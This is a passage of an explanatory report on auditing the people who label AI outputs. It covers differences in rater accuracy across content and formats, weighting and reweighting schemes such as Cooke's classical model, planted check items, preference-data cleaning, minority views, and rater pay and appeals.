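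If each judgement was a simple yes or no, the programmers accepted 74% of correct assertions and 51% of incorrect ones. That gives a d′ of 0.62, compared with Rater A's 2.12, and a c of −0.33, so they were poor at telling correct assertions from incorrect ones and tended to accept both. A high base rate of correct assertions could hide this weakness, because their overall accuracy would be about 72% if nine in ten assertions were correct, compared with 62% if half were. Poor plain-language explanations reduced the odds of an accurate judgement by 42% (p = 0.037) and made programmers more confident.

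These figures are averages across programmers. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) comes closer to comparing raters across content, because it relates people's characteristics to their accuracy on right and wrong chatbot answers. People who trusted chatbots more were more accurate when the chatbot was right and less accurate when it was wrong. People more familiar with chatbots were also less accurate when the answer was wrong.

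The reversal for trust seems to come from how harshly raters judge rather than how skilled they are, so a developer who tested trusting raters only on a strong model's output would overestimate their skill.

People also differed in ways that the measured characteristics didn't explain. When the chatbot was wrong, a person one standard deviation above the average had almost three times the average person's odds of finding the correct answer. The questions also varied in difficulty, partly because very few people answered one of them correctly, so the results may depend on which questions the researchers chose. The participants were looking for answers themselves, which isn't quite the same task as labelling a chatbot's answer.

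*What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) fact-checked a sample of 50 ordinary conversations and found only 12 responses with factual claims, nine of which contained at least one error. In two cases, the user had picked the answer with the most mistakes. By contrast, one user, an expert on Italian comics, questioned the model until it made something up. These cases fit the idea that a rater's knowledge matters more on some subjects than on others, but they are far too few to estimate an error rate.

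### Research ideas before and after testing

One study gives separate correlations between labels and later outcomes for two types of content. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, started with experts' ratings of research ideas, some by people and some by an AI system based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They then had 43 researchers carry out one idea each, over about 100 hours on average. Another 58 experts reviewed the finished projects without knowing whose ideas they were. The correlations between the ratings before and after were:

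| Rating | 24 AI ideas | 19 human ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | −0.02 | −0.08 |
| Excitement | −0.32 | 0.21 |
| Effectiveness | 0.17 | 0.02 |
| Overall | −0.09 | 0.16 |

The largest of the four differences is for excitement, but with so few ideas the 95% intervals run from about −0.64 to 0.10 for AI ideas and from −0.28 to 0.60 for human ones. A direct test of that difference gives p = 0.10, so the study doesn't establish that the validity of expert ratings differs between AI and human ideas. It suggests that expert ratings of an untested idea predict little about how reviewers will rate the result.

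The low correlations are partly due to the criterion. Each project's outcome is measured by four or five reviews, which contain random error, and it also depends on the skill of the person who carried out the idea. Si and colleagues reduced the risk of a systematic difference in skill by assigning ideas at random within the topics each researcher had chosen, but skill still adds noise because only one researcher carried out each idea.

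There is better evidence that the original experts were too generous to AI ideas. Before the work began, they rated AI ideas 1.17 points higher than human ideas for effectiveness, on a scale of one to ten. Afterwards, AI ideas scored 0.66 points lower than human ideas. Ratings of AI ideas therefore fell 1.83 points more than ratings of human ideas, and Si and colleagues report a p-value of 0.003 for this difference.

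Comparing the falls in this way assumes that an idea rated one point higher before the work should score one point higher after it, a slope of 1. The low correlations imply a slope near 0. The gap between the regression lines would then be only about 0.7 points, and the 0.66-point difference in final scores could easily be chance (p = 0.27). If both gaps are real, AI ideas did worse than human ideas with the same initial rating, and had received higher initial ratings than human ideas with the same outcome. Random error alone would not produce this combination, but it would occur if the initial raters were generous towards AI ideas.

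Whether the final scores differed significantly depended on the unit of analysis. Human ideas scored significantly higher on four of five measures when Si and colleagues treated all 181 reviews as independent, but none of the differences was significant when they averaged the reviews of each idea.

### Preference, correctness and the results of training

Preference labels are harder to check because a preferred answer needn't be correct. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024), which introduced Preference Proxy Evaluations, used 16,038 votes by 6,120 people on Chatbot Arena, a public website for comparing AI models. It also used 2,555 other prompts whose answers a program could check. The two sets contain different answers, so we can't tell from them how often voters chose the correct answer.

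Frick and colleagues' results show that a model can predict votes without predicting correctness. Their baseline NaiveVerbosityModel, which favours longer answers, picked the answer that people preferred 60% of the time on hard prompts. But on prompts with checkable answers, it picked the correct one only 46% of the time on average, and 31% of the time on programming problems.

To see which measure best predicted training results, Frick and colleagues used nine reward models to train nine copies of a small language model and collected 12,190 votes on the results. The trained copies scored from 1172 to 1216, so the best would win about 56% of votes against the worst. The untrained model scored 1178, and four of the nine copies scored slightly lower, although the intervals overlap.

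A reward model's accuracy on human preferences best predicted these scores. Frick and colleagues report a correlation of 0.77 for their evaluations, but with nine models the 95% interval runs from about 0.2 to 0.95. The true correlation is probably lower, because they compared many measures and reported the strongest. The outcome also came from votes on the same website as the preference data, so a shared taste for long answers could have raised the correlation. When they adjusted the final votes for style, the correlations with preference accuracy fell slightly, while those with correctness stayed the same.

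For most measures, a reward model's results on its weakest categories predicted the outcome better than its average result did. Frick and colleagues suggest that training exploits any weak area. If so, developers have good reason to check each content type separately, though the experiment tested reward models, not human raters.

Later work suggests a weaker link between benchmark scores and training results. *RewardBench 2* (2025) found that a reward model's benchmark score predicted how well it picked the best of several answers, but predicted results after PPO, a common reinforcement learning method, much less reliably. Reward models with scores from 49.8 to 68.5 all produced similarly good language models, and only the weakest did noticeably worse.

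*Personalized RewardBench* (2026) reports that its own benchmark has a rank correlation of 0.37 with results after PPO, compared with 0.03 and 0.14 for two other benchmarks. These values are consistent with rankings of six models, in which case none would be significant, because a rank correlation across six models has to reach about 0.89. Neither these results nor the earlier ones show that removing the raters who are worst at predicting preferences would improve the trained model.

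Public voting sites are also poorly suited to comparing individual raters. On Chatbot Arena, the platform chooses which two models answer, but visitors write their own prompts, according to *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026). Someone who votes mostly on code can't easily be compared with someone who votes mostly on recipes, because both the voter and the content differ. Collecting more votes doesn't solve this, and the votes would still record preferences. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026), which analyses about 137,000 votes from a French government-backed site, notes that rankings based on such votes don't directly measure factual accuracy.

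### Experts as raters and as the criterion

Expert labels, which developers often use to check ordinary raters, can themselves be unreliable on hard items. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) split texts by whether several language models agreed on their labels. Experts agreed with one another on 93% of the texts where the models agreed, but only 60% of those where the models disagreed.

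Suppose there were two possible labels, one of them correct, and experts erred independently and equally often. They would then be right on about 96% of the easier texts and 72% of the harder ones. A rater who was right on 90% of both would match an expert on 87% of the easier texts and 68% of the harder ones. The whole gap would come from the criterion, here the experts' labels, as with the doctors' scores earlier.

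Three communication experts each gave 1,050 labels for *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025), and they mostly but not always agreed. They also helped write the paper, which concludes that expert labels should not be treated as ground truth for this task.

Comparisons of experts with lay raters often measure agreement rather than validity. In *Search Arena* (2025), three experts reviewed 100 users' votes on answers from models with web search, and agreed with the users 68% of the time, excluding ties. The 95% interval is at least as wide as 59% to 77%, so the users weren't voting at random. The disagreements may come from users' mistakes, experts' mistakes and differences in taste.

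The degree of expertise also matters, but its effect can depend on the measure. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026) compared an AI judge of research answers with near-experts and with deep experts, whose knowledge matched the topic more closely. The judge agreed with 43.3% of near-experts' assessments and 54.7% of deep experts', but its scores correlated more strongly with those of near-experts. When experts reviewed cases where the judge had disagreed with them, near-experts deferred to it more often than deep experts did. Without an independent check of the answers, these results don't show which group was more accurate.

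Expertise may not protect raters from being swayed by irrelevant features. In *Do Comments and Expertise Still Matter?*, Li, Treude and Turel (2025) gave programmers AI-written JavaScript with or without comments. Comments affected how much of the code programmers adopted, regardless of their expertise. This resembles the rater from the first section who approved code for its tidy comments. However, the experiment measured how closely people's solutions matched the AI's, not whether they accepted faulty code.

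### Audio, text and the form of the question

Labels can also change when the content stays the same. Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly (2026), in *Same Words, Different Judgments*, had 94 raters compare pairs of answers to 100 prompts, assigning each rater at random to read the answers or hear them in a synthetic voice. About nine people rated each answer in each format. The two groups' average ratings favoured the same answer for 53 of the 100 prompts, which is close to chance.

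Noise alone would lower this figure. The average ratings had a reliability of 0.81 for audio and 0.74 for text, a difference that could be chance. If both groups had the same underlying preferences, and the rating gaps between paired answers were as reliable as the ratings, the groups would favour the same answer on about 78% of prompts. But the gaps may be less reliable, because part of the measured reliability comes from differences between prompts. In a separate test, the effect of the format varied from prompt to prompt by more than chance would explain.

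Raters gave longer answers higher ratings in both formats, but the effect was weaker for audio. Audio labels might be better if length distracts raters from quality, or worse if listeners miss useful detail. Broukhim and colleagues had no criterion that could show which was true.

The form of the question also matters. In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) had 33 graduate students label 720 pairs of answers, with two students labelling each pair. The students scored each answer from one to five, and at another time chose between the two answers or declared no preference.

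Students agreed with each other about equally in both formats, with a weighted kappa of 0.48 for scores and 0.43 for choices. But when Dsouza and Kovatchev turned the scores into choices, a student's two verdicts on the same pair matched only 60% of the time. Many mismatches involved a tie in one format, and counting ties as compatible with either choice raises the match rate to 88%. The students did each format only once, so some of the mismatches may be the ordinary inconsistency that Ghafouri and colleagues studied.

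Only about a quarter of the pairs that caused large disagreements among students in one format also did so in the other. A developer who drops disputed items would therefore drop different ones depending on how the question was asked. This study and the one on audio show that a rater's measured accuracy in one format may not carry over to another. Neither study has outcome data, so neither shows that a format lowers validity.

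### Few comparisons of raters across content

An audit for differential validity needs differences between raters, differences between content types and a checked outcome in the same data. The main studies compare as follows:

| Study | Comparison of raters | Comparison of content or format | Checked outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues | Only to check the average result | Output before and after training | Unit tests; readers without a time limit |
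| *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* | Main results are averages | Correct and incorrect assertions | Known correctness |
| *The Decision to Verify* | Trust, familiarity and other traits | Correct and incorrect chatbot answers | Known answers |
| Si and colleagues | Main results are averages | AI and human ideas | Reviews of finished projects |
| Frick and colleagues | Reward models and AI judges | Several kinds of prompt | Correctness for some prompts; votes for others |
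| *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* | Near-experts and deep experts | None | None |
| Broukhim and colleagues | None | Audio and text | None |
| Dsouza and Kovatchev | None | Scores and choices | None |

Only *The Decision to Verify* relates differences between people to differences in content and checks the result against known answers. However, it divides content into right and wrong answers, not into subjects such as code and medical advice. The earlier studies of summaries and hate speech had many raters and varied content, but no independent standard to check the labels against. There is therefore very little direct evidence on whether a particular person's labels are informative about one subject but not another.

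Showing that one rater's accuracy differs more between content types than another's takes a lot of data. Suppose two raters are each right about 80% of the time, and a developer wants to know whether the gap between code and medical advice is 10 points larger for one of them. To have an 80% chance of detecting this, the developer needs about 500 checked items per rater for each content type, twice as many as it takes to detect a 10-point difference between the raters on code alone. The programmers in the study by Wen and colleagues labelled roughly 25 programs from each version of the model.

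## Reweighting, retraining or removing raters

A developer will rarely have 500 checked items for each rater and content type, but still has to decide what to do with the labels and the people who gave them. The remedy should follow from the cause:

| What the audit finds | Remedy |
|---|---|
| The rater is strict or lenient but tells good answers from bad | Adjust the labels for severity and let the rater carry on |
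| The rater consistently reads a term such as "helpful" differently | Clarify the instructions and have a sample labelled again |
| Skill is low on one content type | Train the rater on that type or assign other work |
| Skill is low everywhere, and fresh items confirm it | Give the labels less weight, retrain or remove the rater |
| All raters fail on the same content | Find another source of truth, such as tests or specialists |

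Ghafouri and colleagues similarly match remedies to causes for preference labels. They would exclude or downweight labels from people who have no real preference, fix tasks that raters misunderstand, and keep real preferences even when they conflict.

### The best weight for each rater

Suppose half of all outputs are good, and a rater labels good and bad outputs correctly with the same probability p. The rater approves a good output with probability p and a bad one with probability 1 − p. An approval therefore multiplies the odds that the output is good by p/(1 − p), and a rejection divides them by the same amount. If raters err independently, the developer can multiply these factors together. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

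log-odds that the output is good = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …, where w = log(p/(1 − p))

Here x is 1 for an approval and −1 for a rejection. The developer accepts the output if the sum is positive. Under these assumptions, no other rule is right more often, because this one always picks the verdict that is more likely to be correct.

| Accuracy | p/(1 − p) | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| 85% (Rater A) | 5.67 | 1.73 |
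| 70% (Rater C) | 2.33 | 0.85 |
| 50% | 1.00 | 0 |
| 30% | 0.43 | −0.85 |

If A approves an output and two raters like C reject it, the sum is just above zero, so A narrowly outvotes them. The weighted vote of these three always matches A's and is right 85% of the time, barely better than the 84.7% for a simple majority. Weighting helps much more if the other two raters are guessing, because a simple majority is then right only 67.5% of the time.

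When sensitivity and specificity differ, approvals and rejections need separate weights. An approval adds log(sensitivity/(1 − specificity)) and a rejection adds log((1 − sensitivity)/specificity). These weights are 2.08 and −1.50 for Rater A, and 3.00 and −0.89 for the stricter Rater B, so B's approvals count for more than A's and B's rejections count for less. This adjusts for B's severity without asking B to rate differently. If good and bad outputs aren't equally common, the developer also adds the log of the base-rate odds.

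For numerical scores, a common choice is to weight each rater by the inverse of their average squared error, as *Expertise-based Weighting for Regression Models with Noisy Labels* (2023) does. If the random errors of raters L and M had variances of 0.25 and 1, L would get 80% of the weight and M 20%. The weighted average would have an error variance of 0.20, compared with 0.31 for a plain average and 0.25 for L alone, so including M's scores helps even though they are noisier.

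A label with a known, positive weight always adds some information, so the main statistical reason to stop using a rater is cost. A majority of five raters like C is right 84% of the time, slightly less often than A alone, so if labels cost the same, the money is better spent on A.

Errors in the accuracy estimates carry over into the weights. A rater who gets 20 out of 20 checked items right would receive an infinite weight, so the developer should use shrunken estimates. The formula also treats raters' shared mistakes as independent evidence.

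### Reversing a bad rater's labels

A rater who is right 30% of the time has a weight of −0.85. This rater's approval is as strong a sign of a bad output as C's approval is of a good one, so reversing the labels would in principle make them right 70% of the time. Such a rater may, for example, be judging outputs well but have confused the two buttons.

In practice, the low score may be luck. If 100 raters guessed on 20 checked items, about six of them would get six or fewer right. Their reversed labels would still be guesses, but would get as much weight as C's. A rater who confused the buttons may also notice the mistake and start giving labels that are right 70% of the time, and reversing those labels would make them wrong 70% of the time.

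The error may also be confined to one kind of item. Suppose a rater is right on 80% of ordinary answers but on only 20% of answers with a hidden flaw, and five-sixths of the checked items have such a flaw. The rater scores 30% on the checked items, but reversing the rater's labels would cut accuracy on ordinary answers from 80% to 20%. When a rater scores far below 50%, it is better to ask what happened than to reverse the labels automatically.

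### Cooke's classical model

Risk analysts have long weighted people by their record on questions with known answers. The best-known method is the classical model, which Roger Cooke developed in the late 1980s. Analysts have since applied it to nuclear safety, food-borne disease and volcanic hazards. For each check question, an expert gives three values. The expert thinks the truth has a 5% chance of falling below the lowest value, a 50% chance of falling below the middle one and a 95% chance of falling below the highest. If the expert is well calibrated, about 5% of the true values will fall below the lowest value, 45% in each of the two middle ranges and 5% above the highest.

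The calibration score is the probability that a well-calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance. Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, gives the test statistic as

T = 2N × Σ sₖ ln(sₖ/pₖ)

where N is the number of questions, pₖ is the expected share of true values in range k, and sₖ is the actual share. The score comes from comparing T with a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. With 20 questions, an expert whose true values fall 2, 8, 8 and 2 times in the four ranges has a T of 1.8 and a score of 0.62. An expert with 4, 6, 6 and 4 has a T of 12.4 and a score of 0.006. Twice as many surprises cut the score about a hundredfold.

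The method multiplies this score by a measure of how narrow the expert's ranges are, since anyone can keep outcomes inside their ranges by making them very wide. It also gives no weight to experts below a cut-off, chosen to give the combined forecast the best score on the check questions. Approve/reject labels don't come with ranges, so a developer would have to ask raters for numerical estimates or replace the calibration score.

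Weights that work on one set of questions may not work on another. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, set weights using 80% of each study's check questions and tested them on the rest. Performance weights beat equal weights in 26 of 33 studies. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, included more studies and found that performance weights did better in 42 of 49. They also shuffled answers at random among the members of each panel. The real panels differed far more in skill than the shuffled ones, so luck alone doesn't explain why some experts did better.

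The winner was the method with the higher product of calibration and informativeness. On new questions, performance weights had a lower average calibration score (0.43) than equal weights (0.54), but their narrower ranges more than made up for this. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) objects that an earlier comparison may favour the method by scoring it with its own weighting formula. The objection has some force here too. However, Colson and Cooke cite a test that doesn't use the formula, in which the performance-weighted median was closer to the truth in 74% of predictions on held-out questions.

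Earlier tests gave mixed results. Clemen found that performance weights did better in 9 of 14 studies, but the difference wasn't significant. Lin and Cheng found a significant advantage in one analysis but not in a larger one. These tests left out one question at a time, which Colson and Cooke consider biased against performance weights. Leaving out a question that an expert answered badly raises that expert's weight in the panel's prediction for that question.

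Calleo simulated panels of experts answering new questions and scored their forecasts with a standard measure of error. Weighting experts in proportion to their performance reduced the error by 13 to 19% compared with equal weights. With the optimised cut-off added, the reduction was at most 6%, and sometimes zero, because nearly all the weight went to one or two experts. Developers should therefore be wary of a rule that picks only the few raters who look best.

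Too few questions, or questions that are too alike, can also give misleading results. Critics cited in *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) argue that ten questions can't show whether an expert is calibrated, and that detecting a difference of 0.1 would take 1,546 judgements. Colson and Cooke report in *Expert elicitation using the classical model to validate experts* that fewer than a third of the experts in the 33 studies were statistically accurate. Some may have failed because one unexpected event affected many answers. In Calleo's simulations with related questions, a test that should reject 5% of well-calibrated experts rejected up to 68%. In three real studies, 18 to 21 questions carried about as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones, although that estimate depends on how the questions are assumed to be related. Likewise,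 fifty check items that all contain the same new kind of bug could make every rater look bad.

*Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (2026) applied Cooke's weights to a panel of AI models. With five check questions per subject, the panel answered 85.85% of test questions correctly, compared with 86.52% under a "global" weighting. With fifty, Cooke's weights did better, with 87.42% correct compared with 86.78%. The gains are small, and no human raters took part.

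### Planted check items

In a labelling project, planted items serve the same purpose as Cooke's check questions. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) argue in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* that these items should have near-certain answers and look like the rest of the work. The answers should be near-certain because even careful raters can disagree. Two careful raters agree 58% of the time when 70% of people prefer one answer, compared with 90% of the time when 95% prefer it. A rater who flipped a coin would agree with a careful rater 50% of the time.

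They tested how much the appearance of planted pairs matters by having 90 online raters each compare nine pairs of answers for safety. Two of the nine pairs were planted. For half of the raters, the planted pairs looked ordinary, and a reward model was almost certain which answer was safer. The other raters got the same pairs with an added instruction to pick a particular answer.

| | Accuracy on the other seven items if the rater passed | If the rater failed | Gap |
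|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary-looking items | 92.2% | 81.1% | 11.1 points |
| Items with an instruction | 90.3% | 83.3% | 7.0 points |

Liu and colleagues conclude that the ordinary-looking items identify good raters better. This is plausible, because raters who recognise a check can be careful on that item alone, but this evidence for it is weak. With 45 raters in each half and seven items per rater, chance could easily produce a four-point difference between the gaps.

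The two requirements also conflict, because items with near-certain answers are unlike borderline ones. Rater A, in the earlier example, is right on 96.5% of clear items and 73.5% of borderline ones. If every planted item were clear, A's weight would be 3.32, almost twice the 1.73 that fits A's ordinary work. A developer who wants to set weights should therefore also plant some borderline items whose answers are determined by an independent criterion, such as hidden tests for code.

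A small set of planted items is also easier for raters to recognise and share. Liu and colleagues suggest using between a few tens and a hundred. They pick candidates with a reward model because this is cheap, but some of its confident answers will be wrong. They therefore suggest that experts check the items, which would also keep the developer from penalising raters who correctly disagree with the reward model.

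### Whether cleaner labels make better models

Attempts to improve models by cleaning preference data have had mixed results. In *Clean First, Align Later*, Yeh and Li (2025) tested 13 cleaning methods on four preference datasets, some labeled by humans and some by AI. After each cleaning, they trained the same language model with Direct Preference Optimization and scored its answers with a separate reward model. The average score rose in only 22 of the 52 combinations of method and dataset.

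The most successful method asked six reward models to vote on each pair and removed the pair if most of them disagreed with the label. Reversing the same labels instead usually did harm:

| Dataset | No cleaning | Suspect pairs removed | Suspect labels reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic-HH | 6.00 | 7.29 | 7.01 |
| UltraFeedback | 4.11 | 4.25 | 4.03 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 6.32 | 8.48 | 3.18 |
| HelpSteer2 | 6.51 | 6.83 | 5.46 |

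Across all the methods, reversing labels raised the score in 3 of 20 cases, and removing data raised it in 19 of 32. The results may overstate the benefit of removal by vote, because reward models both chose the pairs to remove and scored the outcome. If these models share a bias toward certain answers, removing labels that conflict with that bias will raise the score even if those labels were correct.

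Data valuation measures how each training example affects the finished model, rather than judging labels in advance. In *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026) first give every example the same weight. They train a reward model for a while, then calculate how slightly increasing each example's weight would change the model's error on a small, trusted set of comparisons. They lower the weights of examples that increase the error, raise the weights of those that reduce it, and repeat.

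Driss and colleagues applied this method to about 155,000 votes from Chatbot Arena. The trusted set contained science, mathematics and coding comparisons, labelled by qualified raters or by checks of mathematical correctness. On separate comparisons of the same kind, the average loss fell from 0.663 with equally weighted votes, only slightly better than the 0.693 expected from guessing, to 0.557 with reweighted votes. When they mixed in votes that Arena had flagged as coming from bots or adversaries, the method lowered the weights of those votes and nearly always recovered the lost performance.

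A trusted set can be more useful for choosing weights than for training. With the same number of trusted comparisons, setting aside 250 to choose the weights and training on the rest worked better than training on all of them. Driss and colleagues acknowledge that earlier studies of reweighting had mixed results, and suggest that some methods failed because they looked only a few training steps ahead.

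These weights apply to individual examples. A developer could average them for each rater, but a low average may only mean that the rater labelled recipes while the trusted set was about mathematics. Huang and colleagues instead weighted the raters themselves, but by their agreement with a consensus. None of these experiments removed raters because their labels failed to predict outcomes, so whether doing so improves a model remains untested.

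### Minority views

The strongest objection to filtering is that it removes people who hold unpopular views along with people who make mistakes. Suppose 70% of items have a factual answer and 30% depend on values, and 80% of raters take the same side on the value items. Every rater is right on 90% of the factual items and follows their own side on 90% of the value items. Raters on the majority side then match the majority's answer on 90% of all items, but raters on the minority side match it on only 66%. A cut-off at 75% agreement would remove the whole minority, although its members are just as accurate on the factual items.

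Raters often split closely on safety labels. In *The Reasonable Effectiveness of Diverse Evaluation Data*, Aroyo, Prabhakaran and colleagues (2023) collected 40 sets of safety labels for each of 990 chatbot conversations. On about a quarter of the conversations, the votes split almost evenly between "safe" and "unsafe". If 40% of a large pool of raters would call a conversation unsafe, the majority of a random panel of five will call it unsafe 32% of the time, so a rater's score against that majority depends partly on who else was on the panel.

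Some of the disagreement was related to raters' gender and country. Women's labels resembled one another and differed from men's, and US raters agreed among themselves more than Indian raters did. Some of it came from raters' inconsistency. Of the 19 people who took part in both rounds, four months apart, 11 contradicted their earlier answers at least ten times. Aroyo and colleagues say more work is needed to tell good disagreement from bad.

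A stated criterion for scoring raters limits the damage. If the developer in the example scores raters only on the factual items, both groups get 90% and nobody is removed for an opinion. The developer can then keep the value-laden labels and report how raters split on them. But this protection depends on who writes the criterion. If a policy classifies one side's view as harmful, the audit will treat a difference in values as an error and remove the people who hold that view, while appearing neutral.

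A developer can also model the differences between raters instead of removing raters. In *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues, 2025), a language model wrote a short description of each rater's values from a sample of their labels, and a second model used the description to predict the rater's other labels. Sorting raters into two groups by these descriptions kept 60% of the usable information about individual raters in a dataset on chatbot toxicity, and 51% in a dataset of US opinion surveys. Grouping raters by their values predicted labels better than sorting them into a similar number of demographic groups. A few groups explained much less on hate speech and moral judgements.

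A developer can use such groups to see when a planned filter would remove everyone who shares an outlook. But the existence of a group doesn't show that its outlook is legitimate, because raters who all miss the same security flaw would also form a group.

### Pay, work and appeals

Lowering the weight of a label doesn't reduce the rater's income, but withholding a bonus or ending the work does. A developer can therefore adjust weights on modest evidence, but should require much more before cutting someone's income. The experiment with two planted items paid a bonus worth half the base pay only to raters who got both items right. A careful rater who is right 90% of the time would lose that bonus 19% of the time.

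Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, compare such all-or-nothing bonuses with pay that rises steadily with the rater's score. They calculate how much a developer loses by having to infer effort from n checks instead of observing it. The loss shrinks in proportion to 1/n with steadily rising pay, but only to 1/√(n log n) with a bonus. At those rates, increasing the checks from 25 to 100 would cut the loss by 75% with steadily rising pay and by about 58% with a bonus. With many checks, a rater offered a bonus can also aim just above the pass mark. However, a bonus gives the developer clearer control over the quality that raters aim for, according to the paper on planted items by Liu and colleagues.

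Both papers assume that raters control how good their labels are by choosing how hard to work. But someone who lacks the knowledge to judge medical advice can't earn the bonus by trying harder, and needs training or different work. If vague instructions caused the bad labels, unpaid retraining makes raters work for free to fix the developer's mistake. Rewarding raters for agreeing with each other also teaches those with unusual opinions to report what they expect others to say.

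*How Humans Help LLMs* proposes checking raters against their own earlier answers, because experts and raters may legitimately prefer different things. This is fairer to raters with minority views, but it can miss raters who are consistently wrong.

Raters should be able to appeal on the grounds that the audit was wrong. The answer key may be mistaken, the instructions may have allowed the label, the rater may have received harder items than others, or the score may rest on too few items. To argue any of this, a rater has to see the disputed items, the expected answers and the reasons for them. Revealing these uses up planted items, so the developer has to keep writing new ones. But appeals can also correct the audit. For example, Rater H could point out the security flaw that the other two raters missed.
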